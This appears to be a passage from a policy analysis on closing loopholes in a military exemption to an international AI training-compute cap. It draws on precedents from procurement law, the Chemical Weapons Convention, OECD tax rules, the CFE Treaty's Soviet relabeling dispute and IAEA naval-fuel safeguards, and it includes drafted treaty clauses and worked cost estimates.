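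The Agusta case also contains a control test. Italy argued that it did not need to invite bids because its relationship with the company had been "in-house" until the end of the 1990s. The court held that a relationship is in-house only if the state controls the company as it would one of its own departments and the company does most of its work for the state. Even a minority private shareholding ruled out that degree of control. Agusta had been partly private since 1974, so Italy lost on this point without the court examining who bought the helicopters.

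Copying this into a treaty would make ownership easy to check, but it would exclude nearly every large American AI developer and most ordinary defense contractors. A ministry can hire a private company to build a warship and still control the ship. The treaty should therefore test who controls the model, regardless of who owns the company. The ministry would have to hold every copy of the parameters, and the company would have no right to use them for its own business.

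A government could try to satisfy the test on paper by taking legal title to the model and licensing it back to the company. Reviewers would have to read the license and find out where the copies were, which is still easier than establishing what the government intended.

| Test | Does the example run qualify? | Cheapest way to change the answer | A real defense project that might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
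| Stated purpose | Yes, once declared | None needed | None |
| Exclusive purpose | No | Promise not to sell to civilians | A medical model shared with ambulances |
| Main purpose | No, if measured by revenue | Measure by importance instead | A model with a large civilian side market |
| Share of funding | Depends on the figures | Count the ceiling and a low chip price | A joint project with a company |
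| Military design | No | Add military data or features | A general-purpose model for military staff |
| Control of the model | No | Transfer title and license it back | A model the ministry rents from a company |

### Matching the size of a run to its purpose

A run could pass any of these tests and still be far larger than its military purpose requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem for toxic chemicals. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity.

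A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government cannot justify a warehouse full of it on the same grounds. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "Principle of Consistency." *Fundamental Provisions*, published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, explains that the rule on types and quantities is an objective element that guards against abuse of the part that depends on intent.

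For a training run, the type would be the kind of model and its training data. A government that said it needed a sonar model would have trouble explaining why it trained the model on 100 trillion tokens of web text. The quantity would be the number of FLOP used in training, and the government would have to show that its stated task needed that many.

Small training runs could supply some of the evidence. Suppose that a ministry wants a model to summarize intelligence reports and measures how often it makes a serious mistake. With invented figures, the error rate is 25% after a run of 10^24 FLOP and 20% after one of 10^25. These two trials would cost about $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, and both are under the cap. If each tenfold increase keeps cutting errors by a fifth, the forecast is:

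- 10^26 FLOP: 25% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16%
- 10^27 FLOP: 16% × 0.8 = 12.8%

If the ministry can accept an error rate of 16%, it can train at the cap and needs no exemption. If it needs 15%, it would have to use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same trend, a fifth of the example run. It could justify the full 10^27 FLOP only if it needed an error rate of about 13%. The ministry would also have to explain why it could not reach its target by further training an existing model, which might take a tiny fraction of the compute.

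This check is weaker for AI than for chemicals. A laboratory can work out how much nerve agent it needs to test a mask, but no level of accuracy is obviously enough for an intelligence service. The ministry could also choose its target to fit a run that the company had already planned. Requirements written before the company proposed the run would be better evidence, as would proof that the ministry had rejected cheaper systems for missing the same target. Forecasts from small runs can also be wrong, especially when post-training improves the model a lot. Still, a government that had to justify 13% rather than 15% would find it harder to obtain an exemption five times larger than it needed.

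The convention also offers a way to soften a strict rule. A plant that unavoidably makes small amounts of the most tightly controlled chemicals as a by-product of lawful work does not count as a weapons plant, as long as they are no more than 3% of its output and it accepts inspection. A treaty could allow a small civilian by-product of a defense run on similar terms, which would let the medical evacuation model pass the test. Drafters would need to measure civilian use by something other than the number of users, because a few civilian customers might use a model more than the whole army does.

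### A principal purpose clause

A company and its government could still arrange a run to pass each test separately. Tax officials face the same difficulty with companies that route income through a country only to use its tax treaty. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, developed a general rule against this in 2015. International Tax Review's *MLI* reports that most signatories to the multilateral tax convention that followed chose this rule without the more detailed alternatives.

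Under the rule in the OECD's *Preventing the Granting of Treaty Benefits in Inappropriate Circumstances*, officials can deny a treaty benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. They don't have to prove what anyone was thinking, and a company can't keep the benefit just by showing that it had another good reason for the arrangement. The rule makes an exception where granting the benefit would fit the treaty's object and purpose.

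Copying the rule word for word would not work for a compute cap. A real defense run above the cap also has exceeding the cap as one of its principal purposes, since otherwise it would not need the exemption. The improper benefit is a larger model for civilian use, so an anti-circumvention clause, which denies an exemption to conduct arranged to evade the treaty, should name that benefit:

> A state may not exempt a training run if one could reasonably conclude from all the relevant facts that a principal purpose of the run, or of any arrangement connected with it, was to obtain a model above the compute cap for civilian use or sale. Civilian use includes training or improving another model for civilian use. This article does not prevent an exemption that the state shows to be consistent with the object and purpose of this treaty.

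The example run falls under this clause because the company's plans describe civilian sales. The clause also covers a token contract for the whole run, a small military deliverable attached to a commercial model, and a commercial run on an army base. The words "any arrangement connected with it" cover a company that trains to just under the cap and has its government declare the rest a new defense run. If the government relabels a run after a challenge, investor presentations from before the dispute would probably be the deciding evidence. The second sentence covers plans to distill the exempt model into a civilian one.

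The clause does not cover a company that honestly trains a model for the armed forces and decides two years later to sell it to civilians, because civilian sale was not a purpose of the original run. It also does not cover a purely military run, however dangerous the model. Applying the clause requires evidence of the run's purpose, and a rival state may have little if the government classifies the contract and the company keeps its sales plans out of writing.

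The final sentence of the clause is also open to abuse. It could protect a ministry that wanted to share a battlefield medicine model with civilian hospitals, but a government might claim that the treaty's purpose includes its members' security and that a stronger domestic AI industry improves that security. The treaty should state its purpose plainly, such as preventing anyone from training models above a certain size without a demonstrated military need.

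Tax lawyers disagree about how much the wording matters. Older rules referred to a transaction's "sole" or "main" purpose, and International Tax Review's *Is the use of holding and finance companies ‘inappropriate’?* dismisses the newer phrase as "more menacing semantics." The change in wording would probably matter more for training runs. A government can nearly always name a serious defense purpose and call it the main one, but it would struggle to deny that selling the model was also important to the company.

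### When the armed forces need a general-purpose model

A defense ministry could fairly object that a test requiring a model to be designed for military use penalizes it for wanting a good general-purpose model, which needs the same broad training data as a commercial one. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) consider the gap between civilian and military applications of AI unusually small, and note that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Under a strict design test, a ministry could train a huge model for sonar but not a more useful one for its headquarters. It might add sonar data to the headquarters model's training data just to qualify.

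Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate AI weapons by how they behave rather than what they are called. That makes sense for a targeting system that engineers can test, but it cannot determine whether a training run should start, because there is no model to test yet.

The objection is good enough that a treaty should let a general-purpose base model qualify as defense work if the government pays for all of the training, controls every copy, and shows that the run is no larger than its purpose needs. Evidence of military design would still help a government's case.

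This would raise costs for defense ministries, because commercial customers would no longer help pay for the largest models. The Pentagon could still buy and adapt any commercial model at or below the cap, but it would have to pay the full $560 million for a run like the example. The Pentagon could afford that, but a small country's defense ministry might not be able to, and it would have good reason to ask for a way to share an exempt run with its allies.

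Suppose that a ministry orders the example run itself, pays for every chip-hour and takes the only copy of the model. The company has no right to sell or learn from it. The run passes the funding and control tests, and the principal purpose clause does not apply. The ministry would still have to explain why it needs 10^27 FLOP. If its only answer is that a rival may be conducting an equally large run, the treaty should explicitly exclude that as a purpose, because both sides could give that answer for a run of any size.

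## Fixing the label before training starts

A government with a good case for exempting a run can still make its claim too late, after the run has exceeded the treaty's cap. On 100,000 chips, the example run uses about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the 10^26 cap on day 12 of 117. If the government first claims the military exemption on day 60, the run has already used 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times the cap, and cost about $288 million. A treaty can prevent late claims by requiring governments to label a run before training starts and forbidding them to change the label later.

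### The Soviet tanks that joined the navy

The closest precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on November 19, 1990. It limited the number of tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged detailed lists of their forces. Within days, the other delegations were questioning the Soviet figures, which left out more than 6,000 weapons.

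The Soviet high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions, army units with their own tanks and artillery, to the naval infantry and a new coastal defense force. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. They also left out armored vehicles that the Strategic Rocket Forces used to guard nuclear missile sites and, without giving a reason, 18 vehicles held by civil defense units.

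The Soviet argument had some basis, since the mandate for the negotiations had excluded naval forces. Drawing on Soviet archives, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020) adds that Moscow said it had redesignated the units well before the talks ended, as part of a reform of its armed forces. For the vehicles at missile sites, Moscow could point to the treaty's exemption for internal security forces.

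The other 21 signatories relied on the treaty's wording. Article III, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, counts "all" weapons of the listed types in the area, apart from seven exceptions such as museum pieces and weapons awaiting export. None covers naval units. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) records that even the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies took this view.

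The treatment of aircraft further weakened the Soviet position. A separate declaration let each alliance keep 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the treaty's limits, with no more than 400 for any one country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, an extract from the Senate report, this was meant to stop Moscow from moving aircraft from its air force to its navy. The negotiators therefore knew how to write a naval exception, and had foreseen the relabeling of aircraft but not of ground weapons. Dmitriy Yazov, the Soviet defense minister, partly conceded this. Wilcox reports that Yazov told the chief American negotiator he would have sought a written exemption for naval ground weapons if he had negotiated the treaty himself.

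### The halt in ratification and the settlement

The Soviet Union submitted corrected data on February 14, 1991, but still left out the naval and rocket forces. The same day, US Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Baker told his Soviet counterpart, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." In later written answers to senators, which the Federation reproduces, he said the limits would be "virtually meaningless" if a state could escape them by moving weapons to organizations that it did not consider part of its conventional forces.

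General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, brought new proposals to Washington in late May. On June 14, the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement alongside the treaty. It could keep the weapons in its naval infantry and coastal defense forces, up to the numbers it had declared, but had to give up the same number elsewhere. That came to 3,738 weapons:

- It would destroy or convert 1,493 inside the treaty area.
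- It would withdraw 1,492 from the area and destroy or convert as many east of the Urals.
- It would modify 753 armored personnel carriers so that they held fewer troops and no longer counted.

The rocket forces' vehicles stayed outside the treaty's limits as internal security equipment, but had a separate ceiling of 1,701. In future, all weapons of the listed types on land in the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a written exception applied. The parties still disagreed about Article III, as Moscow maintained that only the new statement limited its naval units, while the others held that the treaty always had.

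This was a good result, but a compute treaty could not reliably repeat it. The dispute lasted 207 days from signature to settlement, longer than the 117 days the example run takes. The United States also had unusual leverage because it had not yet ratified the treaty. Once a compute cap was in force, a state could not apply the same pressure without threatening to leave. CFE also limited a total, so the Soviet Union could make up for its naval tanks by destroying others. A cap on each training run would not allow this, because canceling a different run does not make an oversized model smaller.

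In March 1994, Russia asked to revise the settlement's pledge on naval infantry and coastal defense (Nichol 1995, *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*). Moscow had also promised in June 1991 to eliminate 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east of the Urals. It missed the 1995 deadline, and the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000 (Federation of American Scientists, *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*).

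### Why the counts differ

The table shows the weapons that the Soviet Union still left out after correcting its data in February 1991.

| Force | Tanks | Armored vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defense | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All four | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

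The total matches the "almost 5,500" in the official US commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. The commentary also says that the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 weapons at signature, and Nichol gives the number as 6,289. The difference of about 830 is presumably the equipment that Moscow agreed to count in February. It belonged to internal security forces and to DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society.

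The settlement's figure of 3,738 weapons covers only the naval infantry and coastal defense forces. Nichol's 3,650 and the 3,439 in a memo from Yazov to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, seem to cover roughly the same group. The Federation of American Scientists history lists 1,791 vehicles for the rocket forces, but the settlement lists 1,701, which fits the official total better.

Two much larger numbers concern other disputes. The Soviet Union said it had moved 57,300 weapons east of the Urals before signing, which was legal. One senator estimated, in additional views attached to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report, that about 18,000 undeclared weapons were still inside the treaty area.

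### The exemption for internal security forces

The settlement left a different label available, because Article III does not count armored vehicles or multipurpose attack helicopters held by forces whose peacetime job is internal security. In *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* (1995), Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, accused Moscow of exploiting this exemption by transferring army divisions to the interior ministry. He wrote that the ministry by then had more than two dozen full-strength divisions, with thousands of tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces exempt from the treaty.

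The claim that Moiseyev's American counterpart suggested the transfer in May 1991 is doubtful, because Lunev offers no evidence for it and the United States had just spent six months opposing the same maneuver. The exemption also does not cover tanks or artillery, and Moscow had accepted in February 1991 that those held by internal security forces counted. The numerical limits follow the narrower wording of Article III, not the treaty's definition of weapons "in service" that Lunev relied on, which leaves out everything such forces hold.

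Even so, a state could legally have moved large numbers of armored vehicles out of the count by transferring them to the interior ministry. Other states could inspect those forces only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse. A compute treaty that exempted training runs based on who carried them out would have the same weakness, because a government could place a company's project under a defense agency without changing anything else about it.

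### Declaring exempt runs in advance

Three short clauses would prevent a government from relabeling a run after it starts:

> A state may exempt a training run only by declaring it to the treaty body at least 30 days before the first computation. The declaration shall give the developer, the site, the military purpose, the maximum number of FLOP, and any existing model from which training will start. Every other training run is civilian, regardless of who develops, pays for or hosts it, or who later uses the model. A state may not exempt a civilian run after its first computation. It may correct a declaration, but may not raise the maximum number of FLOP.

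Small trial runs would not count as the first computation unless the exempt run continued from their parameters. If all trial runs counted, a ministry could not gather evidence about how large a model it needed.

The Scher draft already requires states to report runs in advance. For a defense ministry acting in good faith, the main drawbacks are delay and disclosure. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for the 30 days would waste $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, but a ministry that planned ahead could use them for something else. Disclosure is more serious, since the ministry would have to reveal that a secret project existed and roughly how large it was. But the CFE states told their rivals how many tanks they had and which units held them, which revealed considerably more than the existence of one training run would.

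If undeclared runs count as civilian by default, a real military project could lose its exemption through a clerical mistake. The ministry would have to stop at the cap and start again, losing up to 12 days and $56 million. To reduce such mistakes, the treaty should have each government name one office that may declare exempt runs. This would also prevent a military from making claims that its own diplomats know nothing about. Wilcox thinks Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, first heard the naval argument in December 1990, at a meeting where a general presented it to Baker.

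The ban on changing labels mostly affects a government whose needs change during a run. If a ministry decided on day 10 that it needed a commercial model to be much larger, it would have to declare a new run and train from the beginning. It would lose at most $56 million, because a lawful civilian run never exceeds the cap.

A ban on late labels is much more expensive for a company hoping to relabel a run only if challenged. In the invented case discussed earlier, such a company expected to pay $2 billion if it waited, against $2.5 billion if it obtained the label in advance. If late claims always fail, waiting costs 0.5 × $6 billion = $3 billion, which is more than labeling in advance. The company would still profit from breaking the cap, since it stands to gain $5 billion. The ban removes its excuse, but other states still have to notice the run and challenge it.

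### Runs under way when the treaty takes effect

Governments and companies will have the most freedom to rearrange their projects just before the rules begin. Baker told senators that the Soviet withdrawals beyond the Urals before signature were not illegal, but "diminished markedly" what Moscow had to destroy. The United States had taken 836 tanks out of its European stocks for the Gulf War, and it agreed to count the tanks it had sent to the Gulf as still in Europe when calculating NATO's reductions.

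Delay would be even more useful under a compute cap. CFE provisionally took effect in July 1992, 20 months after signature. In that time, 100,000 chips could complete five runs like the example, one after another. The cap should therefore apply provisionally from signature, as CFE's exchange of military data did. A transitional clause could say:

> Within 30 days of signature, each state shall list every training run in progress that has used more than a tenth of the compute cap, and every existing model trained above the cap. A run in progress is civilian unless the state shows that it had ordered and begun paying for the run as military work before negotiations opened. A civilian run already above the cap shall stop, and one below it may continue until it reaches the cap.

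The cutoff has to come before the negotiations start, not just before the signing. Otherwise a government could use Moscow's argument that it had reorganized its forces well before the talks ended. The CFE Treaty also allowed exceptions only if they were consistent with a state's "normal practices." If an AI treaty used similar wording, a government that had always bought finished commercial models would struggle to explain why it ordered a base model just before the talks.

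This is the most expensive clause for an honest government. A real defense run that began during the negotiations and had reached day 60 would have to stop, and the ministry would lose about $288 million of work. But the ministry would know the cutoff date from the first day of talks, so it could delay large runs until the terms were clear, or start one knowing the risk.

Companies could keep and sell models they finished before the treaty was signed, even those above the cap. A rule removing these models from the market would be hard to enforce and would give companies and their governments a strong reason to oppose the treaty.

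### A narrow emergency exception

A state that has just come under attack may not be able to wait 30 days. Without some provision for this, its government would probably ignore the treaty, but a loose provision would be easy to abuse. In April 1995, while Russian troops were fighting in the breakaway region of Chechnya, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev proposed that CFE not count weapons in areas of combat. Nichol reports that most Western experts rejected the idea. Russia had sent those troops itself, so under Grachev's rule a government could have suspended the limits by starting a war.

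The exception should depend on something that the government cannot bring about alone:

> A state under armed attack on its own territory by another state may exempt a training run without advance notice, including a civilian run that has not yet passed the compute cap. It shall notify all parties within 48 hours, and in any case before the run passes the cap. The run may not use more than twice the cap, and the state shall hold every copy of the resulting model.

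The limit is in FLOP because a limit in days would allow states with larger clusters to do far more computation. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The planned power supply at Fort Bliss could support 2 million H100s, which would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. Notice is required before the run passes the cap because a cluster of a million chips would reach it in 28 hours, well within the 48-hour limit.

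Some governments would find this exception too narrow, because it excludes states that expect an attack, are defending an ally, or are fighting an insurgency. Those states could still declare an ordinary exempt run and wait the 30 days. The exception also does not cover a commercial run that was already over the cap when the attack came.

### Classifying the records afterward

A government that cannot change a run's label might still hide evidence about the run. Keeping a run's records secret limits who may read them but does not change the treaty label, which determines how large the run may be. A company can keep a civilian model's training methods secret, and a ministry could train an exempt model openly. Secrecy did not affect which tanks counted under CFE either. In June 1991, the US government gave senators a 125-page response to their questions about the treaty and classified most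 of it, although much of the information was already in the press.

US classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post by the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system. Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A company's own training logs and sales forecasts would normally not qualify. But a contract signed on day 60 could make the logs a deliverable, and officials could then classify at least the records the company produced for the government from that day on.

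As issued in 2009, the order allows late classification. It forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. If someone has already requested a record under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may still classify it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. The order sets stricter conditions for reclassifying information that the government has declassified and released.

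These limits would not help a rival state much. The document-by-document rule applies only to freedom of information requests, so a treaty challenge would not trigger it. Declassification appeals end with a panel that includes senior officials of the government claiming the exemption.

The better protection is to put the important record out of the government's reach before training starts:

> A state does not change a run's label by classifying a record. The treaty body shall keep every declaration it receives, even if the state later classifies its own copy.

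A ministry that did not want to reveal a training run's exact military purpose could keep the page describing it private and give the treaty body only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the page's text. If the ministry rewrote the purpose after a challenge, the page would no longer match the hash.

Treating undeclared runs as civilian by default also makes hiding records less useful. If a government has not declared a run, other states don't need the company's sales plans to establish the run's label. They only have to show that the run went over the cap.

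### When the armed forces adopt a civilian model

A late claim that a training run was defense work is most sympathetic when a company trained the base model for civilian use, and the military later came to rely on it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. If another state then challenged the original training run, officials could truthfully call the model part of the country's defenses.

A training run's label should not change if the armed forces later adopt the model. They need no exemption to use a model whose run stayed within the cap. If the run exceeded the cap, granting an exemption for later military use would let any company excuse a breach by giving the armed forces a free copy.

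Further training is a harder case. Suppose a company trains a base model with exactly 10^26 FLOP, and a ministry then uses 10^23 FLOP to adapt a copy with classified data. The total is 0.1% over the cap, which hardly justifies an international dispute. A treaty could allow anyone to use an additional 1% of the cap to adapt a lawful base model. That would be 10^24 FLOP, enough for ten such projects on the same copy. Because companies could use the allowance too, nobody would need a defense label to get it.

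But the ministry might instead want to continue pretraining its copy until the total reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The treaty could treat the continuation as a new exempt run if the ministry declared it first and counted all the earlier computation. This would avoid wasted work, but it would let the company in the example split its run in two at the cap. Reviewers would then have to rely on the principal purpose clause, or on the ministry keeping the finished model away from the company.

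A stricter rule would require every exempt run to start from scratch or from another exempt model, except in the emergency described above. In this case, the ministry would spend an extra $56 million and 12 days repeating the civilian training, on top of the $224 million for the rest of the run. The added expense and delay are acceptable because inspectors could check compliance by tracing the run's initial parameters, without judging anyone's motives.

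Models that predate the treaty are the main complication, because some would already exceed the cap and would cost more to replace. If the guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5 is right, repeating its training would cost about $168 million at the same price. Negotiators could let ministries start exempt runs from the older models on the transitional list, since no company could add a model after the list closed.

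## Limiting exempt training and its return to civilian use

A government can declare a run on time, give it a believable military purpose, and still plan to let the company sell the model. Other states may suspect this but never find evidence. Two clauses would help them even without it. A quota would limit how much exempt training a state could do each year, and a return rule would put an exempt model back under the compute cap if it entered civilian use.

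### A yearly quota

Suppose a country has 2 million chips, each equivalent to an H100. An H100's rated speed is nearer 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second than the round figure used so far, so at 50% utilization each chip performs 0.99 × 10^15. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, the country could perform:

2 million × 0.99 × 10^15 × 31.5 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

A 1% quota would allow 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP of exempt training, too little for the example run. A 2% quota, about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, would permit that run and leave room for another of twice the cap. Even under the 1% quota, the ministry that needed about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for its intelligence summaries could train that model and two more of the same size.

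With a quota on exempt training, nobody has to establish what each run is for. If a government uses part of its quota on a commercial run, it has less left for its armed forces, so defense officials have a reason to turn companies away.

But scarcity could also make the defense label more valuable. A government with room for one large exempt run might give it to a favored company, which would then be the only one in the country above the cap. A company expecting $5 billion in profit could easily outbid the ministry's own projects. The quota works much better alongside a return rule, because a company that can't sell the model has little reason to bid.

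Drafters also have to decide whether to set the quota as a percentage or a fixed number. The table shows what the two percentages would allow countries of different sizes.

| H100-equivalent chips | FLOP per year | 1% quota | 2% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 million | 6.2 × 10^28 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 4 million | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

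The smallest country gains nothing, because either percentage allows it less compute than the 10^26 cap its ministry may already train up to. The largest can do the example run even at 1%. A country with 2 million chips could double its quota by building one more site the size of the one planned at Fort Bliss. A fixed quota, the same for every state, would not grow when a country built more sites.

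A company could also try to split a run between two years. The example run takes 117 days, so if it started in early November, half of the computation would fall in each year and fit under that year's 1% quota. And a large state could use up its small allies' quotas by hosting their exempt runs in its own data centers. A clause could deal with both:

> The maximum FLOP that a state declares for its exempt runs may not exceed 6 × 10^26 in any calendar year. Each run counts in full in the year it starts, together with all earlier computation used to train the model. It counts against the state that hosts the chips and against every state that receives the model. A state may not save or transfer unused quota.

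Emergency runs should count too, though a state under attack that had used up its quota could borrow from the next year's.

Inspectors could enforce a stricter version just by counting chips. If a state confined exempt training to 20,000 H100-equivalents at declared sites, those chips could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year running nonstop, and the example run would take 19 months.

A quota has drawbacks for honest governments as well. A ministry with a real need for a larger model could not train it. Governments may also come to see the quota as an entitlement and use all of it every year, particularly if they can't carry over what is left.

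### Quantity limits on chemical weapons agents

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* limits states' use of Schedule 1 chemicals, which are mostly warfare agents and their close precursors, even for lawful purposes. Under Part VI of its verification annex, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time for all permitted purposes combined, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

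Most production has to take place at a single small facility. Outside it, the convention allows:

- up to 10 kilograms a year at one other facility, for protection against chemical weapons;
- up to 10 kilograms a year at each approved facility doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work;
- less than 100 grams a year at laboratories doing such work, which do not have to declare it.

The one-tonne limit is the same for every country, regardless of size. The convention also restricts equipment at the single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters and the vessels larger than 5 liters may hold no more than 500 liters in total. A plant that small cannot make a large quantity quickly, whatever its owner intends. A limit on the number of chips at exempt sites would work the same way.

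The limit on holdings stops a state from building up a stockpile through yearly additions that are each lawful. A ministry can't store FLOP, but it can accumulate computation in one model by continuing to train it each year. The quota clause therefore counts a model's earlier computation again each time its training continues.

Quantity limits protect other states less well in AI than in chemical weapons. Chemical arsenals ran to thousands of tonnes, so a state that cheats within a one-tonne limit gains little militarily, but a single AI model could be what other states fear. The suggested quota would permit two runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the size guessed for Claude Fable 5. It would keep exempt models within about six times the cap but would not ensure that they were harmless.

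### How nuclear material leaves inspection and returns

The closest precedent for the return rule is in nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. But the treaty does not forbid some military uses, such as powering submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets the terms on which a state can take material out of safeguards for such a use.

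The state first informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are suspended. The two then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must also keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.

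Safeguards apply again "as soon as the nuclear material is reintroduced into a peaceful nuclear activity," and nobody has to show that the state planned that return from the start.

The IAEA agrees to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. A compute treaty could divide the work in the same way, with the treaty body counting exempt runs and governments deciding which ones they need most.

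Paragraph 14 is vaguer about who must consent. The Vienna research center VCDNP (2023) recounts that the IAEA's director general first proposed requiring the agency's 35-state Board of Governors to approve each arrangement. The final text requires only the agreement of "the Agency," which VCDNP concludes does not necessarily mean Board approval. A compute treaty should name the body that has to agree.

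### The submarine cases

Paragraph 14 dates from the early 1970s, but as of September 2026 no state had completed an arrangement under it. Australia is the furthest along. Under AUKUS, its defense partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones. It would first acquire complete submarines and later install complete, welded power units in submarines built at home, beginning in the early 2040s.

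The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the agency and Australia were still discussing when the arrangement would apply, how long it would last, and when safeguards would resume. Requiring safeguards to resume "as soon as" the fuel returns to peaceful use leaves the timing unclear, because used fuel might leave a submarine years before anyone puts it to such use.

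Talks continued in Australia in March 2026, and inspectors had been collecting environmental samples at relevant sites, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). Australia and the IAEA had still not agreed on an arrangement in September, when Britain spoke for the three partners in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). Once they agree on one, it will go to the Board for "appropriate action," a phrase that leaves open whether the Board has to approve it.

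China has objected to the AUKUS submarine project at repeated IAEA Board meetings. Britain dismisses its complaints as politically motivated, but critics with no submarine fleet to protect have also objected. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programs will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system, and expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. A document that the IAEA circulated in 2025 contains the related objection that AUKUS would transfer large amounts of weapons-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state without nuclear weapons. Britain replies that the treaty permits a transfer at any enrichment level if the material is not for weapons and the transfer follows the safeguards rules. Both sides may be right, since an exemption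 can be lawful and still dangerous.

Brazil is negotiating under a safeguards agreement with different wording. The agreement, which also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, provides for "special procedures" when a state uses nuclear material to propel a vehicle. Brazil plans to make the fuel itself, in plants already under safeguards. It sent the IAEA a proposal in May 2022, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil. Later that year, the IAEA presented measures meant to protect Brazil's secrets while showing that it had not diverted any fuel. In September 2024, inspectors tested a procedure for checking the design of a prototype reactor on land.

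The talks had sped up by November 2025, as Shimizu (2025) said on Japan's behalf in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*. Brazil has time to finish them, since its first nuclear-powered submarine is 13 years late and its navy wants another $194 million a year, as Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*.

South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it also wanted to begin consultations under its version of paragraph 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The Board took up each of the three countries as a separate agenda item on November 18, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

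A compute treaty cannot leave this much to later negotiation. Australia announced its plan in March 2023 and still had no arrangement three and a half years later, while the example run takes less than four months. The treaty should contain the standard terms, including a definition of return. It could also borrow the IAEA's rule on advance notice. The IAEA must know what the material is and how much to expect before it enters an arrangement, which gives inspectors a record to compare with what comes back.

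### Britain's withdrawals from safeguards

Britain has far more experience of taking nuclear material out of safeguards, under looser rules. As ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* explains, the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-armed states to accept safeguards. Britain offered to do so voluntarily, to answer the complaint that inspections put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. (ONR is Britain's nuclear regulator.)

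The agreement that took effect in 1978 let Britain withdraw material for national security reasons. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1983), the government said the agreement was not intended to assure other countries that civil material would stay out of defense work.

Hansard's *Nuclear material* records that Britain had given 591 advance notices of withdrawal from safeguards by July 1998. That is about 31 a year since 1979. Most were for temporary withdrawals, or for permanent transfers of material such as depleted uranium for shielding and small samples for research. According to an earlier answer in Hansard's *Safeguards agreement*, defense sites processed the temporarily withdrawn material and then returned it to safeguards at civil sites.

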